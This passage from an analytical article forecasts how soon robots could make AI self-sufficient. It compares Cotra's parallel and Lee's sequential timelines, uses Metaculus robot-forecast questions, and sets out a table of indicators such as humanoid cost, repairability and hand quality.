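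Lee assumes that much more of the work happens in sequence, because he starts the ten to twenty years of mass production only when someone has a working prototype. If software and bodies both took 5 years and the residual tasks 4, the total under his assumption would be 19 to 29 years. According to Fortune (2026), even Elon Musk, who wants to sell Tesla's Optimus to the public by the end of 2027, has warned that the roll-out will be "agonizingly slow".

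Companies are building robots without waiting for good software, which favours Cotra's arrangement. But some of what they are building may be of little use later. Finger joints need much smaller reducers than knees or elbows, and Denain and Rivière warn that existing suppliers may not have enough capacity to make the smaller ones. If useful robots need complex hands, part of the production step would have to wait until someone had designed them. That makes the twelve-year row of the table more realistic than the ten-year one.

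Whether the steps run in sequence or in parallel also affects how much a forecaster should react to news. If capable software took two years instead of five, the forecast would fall from twenty years to seventeen with the steps in sequence. With the first three in parallel, it would stay at ten, because everyone would still be waiting for production. So a breakthrough in robot software should hardly change Cotra's date unless it also helps people design bodies or build factories. She expects very intelligent AI to help with those tasks too.

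So far the example treats each duration as certain. Suppose instead that 5, 5, 6 and 4 years are medians, that each step has a constant chance of finishing in any year once it has started, and that the steps are independent. The chance that software, bodies and production are all ready within six years is only 16%, since any of them could be late. The median for the whole process rises from 20 years to about 26 if the steps run in sequence, and from 10 to about 18 if they run in parallel.

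Assuming a constant annual chance probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because it allows for a mass-production industry being finished in its first month, which is unrealistic. If one advance in AI sped up software, robot bodies and production together, they would also be more likely to finish at around the same time, and the median for parallel steps would fall back towards ten years. Still, a forecaster who adds up best guesses will tend to give a date that is too early, and the error is especially large for steps that run in parallel.

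### Forecasts for robots

Forecasts of narrower events can replace some of the invented durations. In 2026 Epoch AI and Metaculus opened a series of ten questions about robots. The table gives the Metaculus estimates as of mid-October.

| Question | Current estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When will commercially available robots build IKEA furniture on their own? | November 2029 | 32 |
| When will commercially available robots build a personal computer on their own? | February 2030 | 23 |
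| When will general-purpose robots build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 60% | 21 |
| What share of high-precision reducers will Chinese firms ship by the end of 2030? | 67.3% | 11 |
| How many robotics companies will reach a value of over $100 billion before 2032? | 5.3 | 15 |
| How many criteria for wide use of robots in American homes will be met before 2033? | 3.7 | 18 |
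| What is the most drone deliveries in any one year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |
| Will Russia or Ukraine deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25% | 40 |
| Will any armed force deploy 5,000 four-legged robots in a conflict zone before 2031? | 40% | 62 |

Building a computer is fairly close to data-centre work, and building a house is close to construction work. But none of the ten questions is about repairing a power station, maintaining a chip factory or fixing another robot, and self-sufficient AI would need to do all three. This gap and the small number of forecasters are both reasons not to rely heavily on any one date.

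The estimate for when robots will be able to build a computer has recently moved earlier. In June 2026 the forecast on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030, based on 19 forecasters. Four months later it was February 2030, so the expected wait had fallen from about 50 months to about 40. GPT-6 Astra came out during those four months, which may explain part of the change.

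If a robot could build a small house in August 2032, about four years of Cotra's ten-year forecast would remain for everything else. Lee could accept the same date and, if that robot counted as his working prototype, still expect ten to twenty more years of production. That would end between 2042 and 2052, around or after the earliest date he finds plausible. Under Cotra's assumption, however, factories would already be making large numbers of robots by 2032. Fortune reports that Bank of America expects yearly humanoid shipments to grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million by 2030.

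A $500 billion project could also make the steps overlap, by building factories before robots were good enough to do useful work in them. Bank of America estimates that funding for humanoid robotics totaled $4.3 billion in 2025. A 60% chance of a single project more than a hundred times that size looks high, though governments and companies often announce projects with bigger budgets than they ever spend.

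### What would change Cotra's and Lee's minds

Cotra and Lee largely agreed on what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra would like a graph of the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids produced. She would also like to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem would be cost, which tends to fall predictably as production grows. Otherwise, someone would still have to invent such a hand, and invention doesn't follow a predictable trend like that.

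Lee would especially watch how much humanoid robots cost and how easy they are to repair. If these robots took over a growing share of jobs, he could imagine that share reaching 100% "after a decade or so", a much shorter delay than his median suggests. If they were spreading by 2030, full automation could come in the early 2040s by his reasoning.

The signs in the table are suggested thresholds based on what Cotra and Lee said, and neither of them has committed to these numbers.

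| What to watch | Latest value | Sign of faster progress | Sign of slower progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids doing paid work | No count of paid hours; about 18% of shipments went to factories and logistics in the first half of 2026 | More than half go there by the end of 2027, with few remote operators | Most still go to shows, shops and research |
| Cost | About $50,000 for a full-sized Chinese model | Under $20,000 for one that can do heavy work | Only small or weak models get cheaper |
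| Repairability | No makers' records over several years; the longest continuous run lasted eight days | Thousands of hours between failures, and robots that replace one another's motors | Joints still wear out within weeks |
| Quality of hands | No agreed measure; Astra fitted a puzzle piece in 2 of 20 attempts | Robots do delicate repairs by feel, behind a panel | Robots still mostly press boxes between their palms |
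| Automation of chip factories | No figure for the whole industry; Samsung reports 85% fewer production staff on converted packaging lines | Robots maintain Samsung's equipment from 2028, as planned | The plan slips, or robots only carry parts |
| Automation of power plants | No map of which tasks people still do | Plants run for months without anyone on site | Repair crews stay the same size |
| People needed to sustain the AI population | No measurement; Cotra guesses tens of millions | Fewer people, and far fewer experts, for each unit of output | Experts grow in number as fast as output |

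Paid work is the row most likely to give a clear answer soon. Fortune cites a Counterpoint projection that logistics, car plants and other factories will have 72% of all humanoid installations by 2027. In early 2026, factories and logistics received about 18% of shipments. A result near 72% would mean that the main use of humanoids had changed, while a result near 18% would suggest that factories still don't find them useful. In a review of what robots can do, Epoch's Rivière and Denain found that robots already navigate commercially, for example to deliver food, but don't yet do most industrial and household tasks commercially.

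As with Waymo's cars, counts of working robots can leave out human labour. Fortune reports that Optimus is doing paid work in Tesla's own factories, so Tesla is both seller and customer. Sacra's investor report *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba* says more than 1,000 Optimus robots are there and claims that remote human operators are crucial to keeping such deployments running. A useful count would therefore subtract the hours of operators and repair staff.

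Price is easier to follow, but it can also mislead. In July 2026 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 74% chance that someone would sell a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video for under $20,000 before 2030, up from 45% in October 2025. Many robots already cost less than that, so the main uncertainty is whether a cheap one will be able to learn. Neither the price nor the ability to learn would show how long the robot lasts.

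Robot hands are hard to score because software can partly make up for what they can't feel. When Benjie Holson issued his robot challenge in IEEE Spectrum, he thought roboticists would need to invent new techniques to get much beyond folding laundry. After robots had beaten the challenge, he told Scientific American that they judge force by watching the rubber on their fingers bend or a knife press into bread, and that this works much better than he had expected. Judging force by sight can't work where the robot can't see, so repairs behind a panel would be a better test than more household chores.

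Suppose a reader thinks Cotra and Lee are equally likely to be right, and each sign of faster progress is three times as likely if Cotra is right as if Lee is. One such sign should move the odds to 3 to 1 in Cotra's favour, and five independent signs would move them to 243 to 1. But one better AI model could make robots cheaper to train, more skilful and more popular with factories at once, so several good signs in the same year might provide little more evidence than one. Progress in durability would add more, because durability depends less on software.
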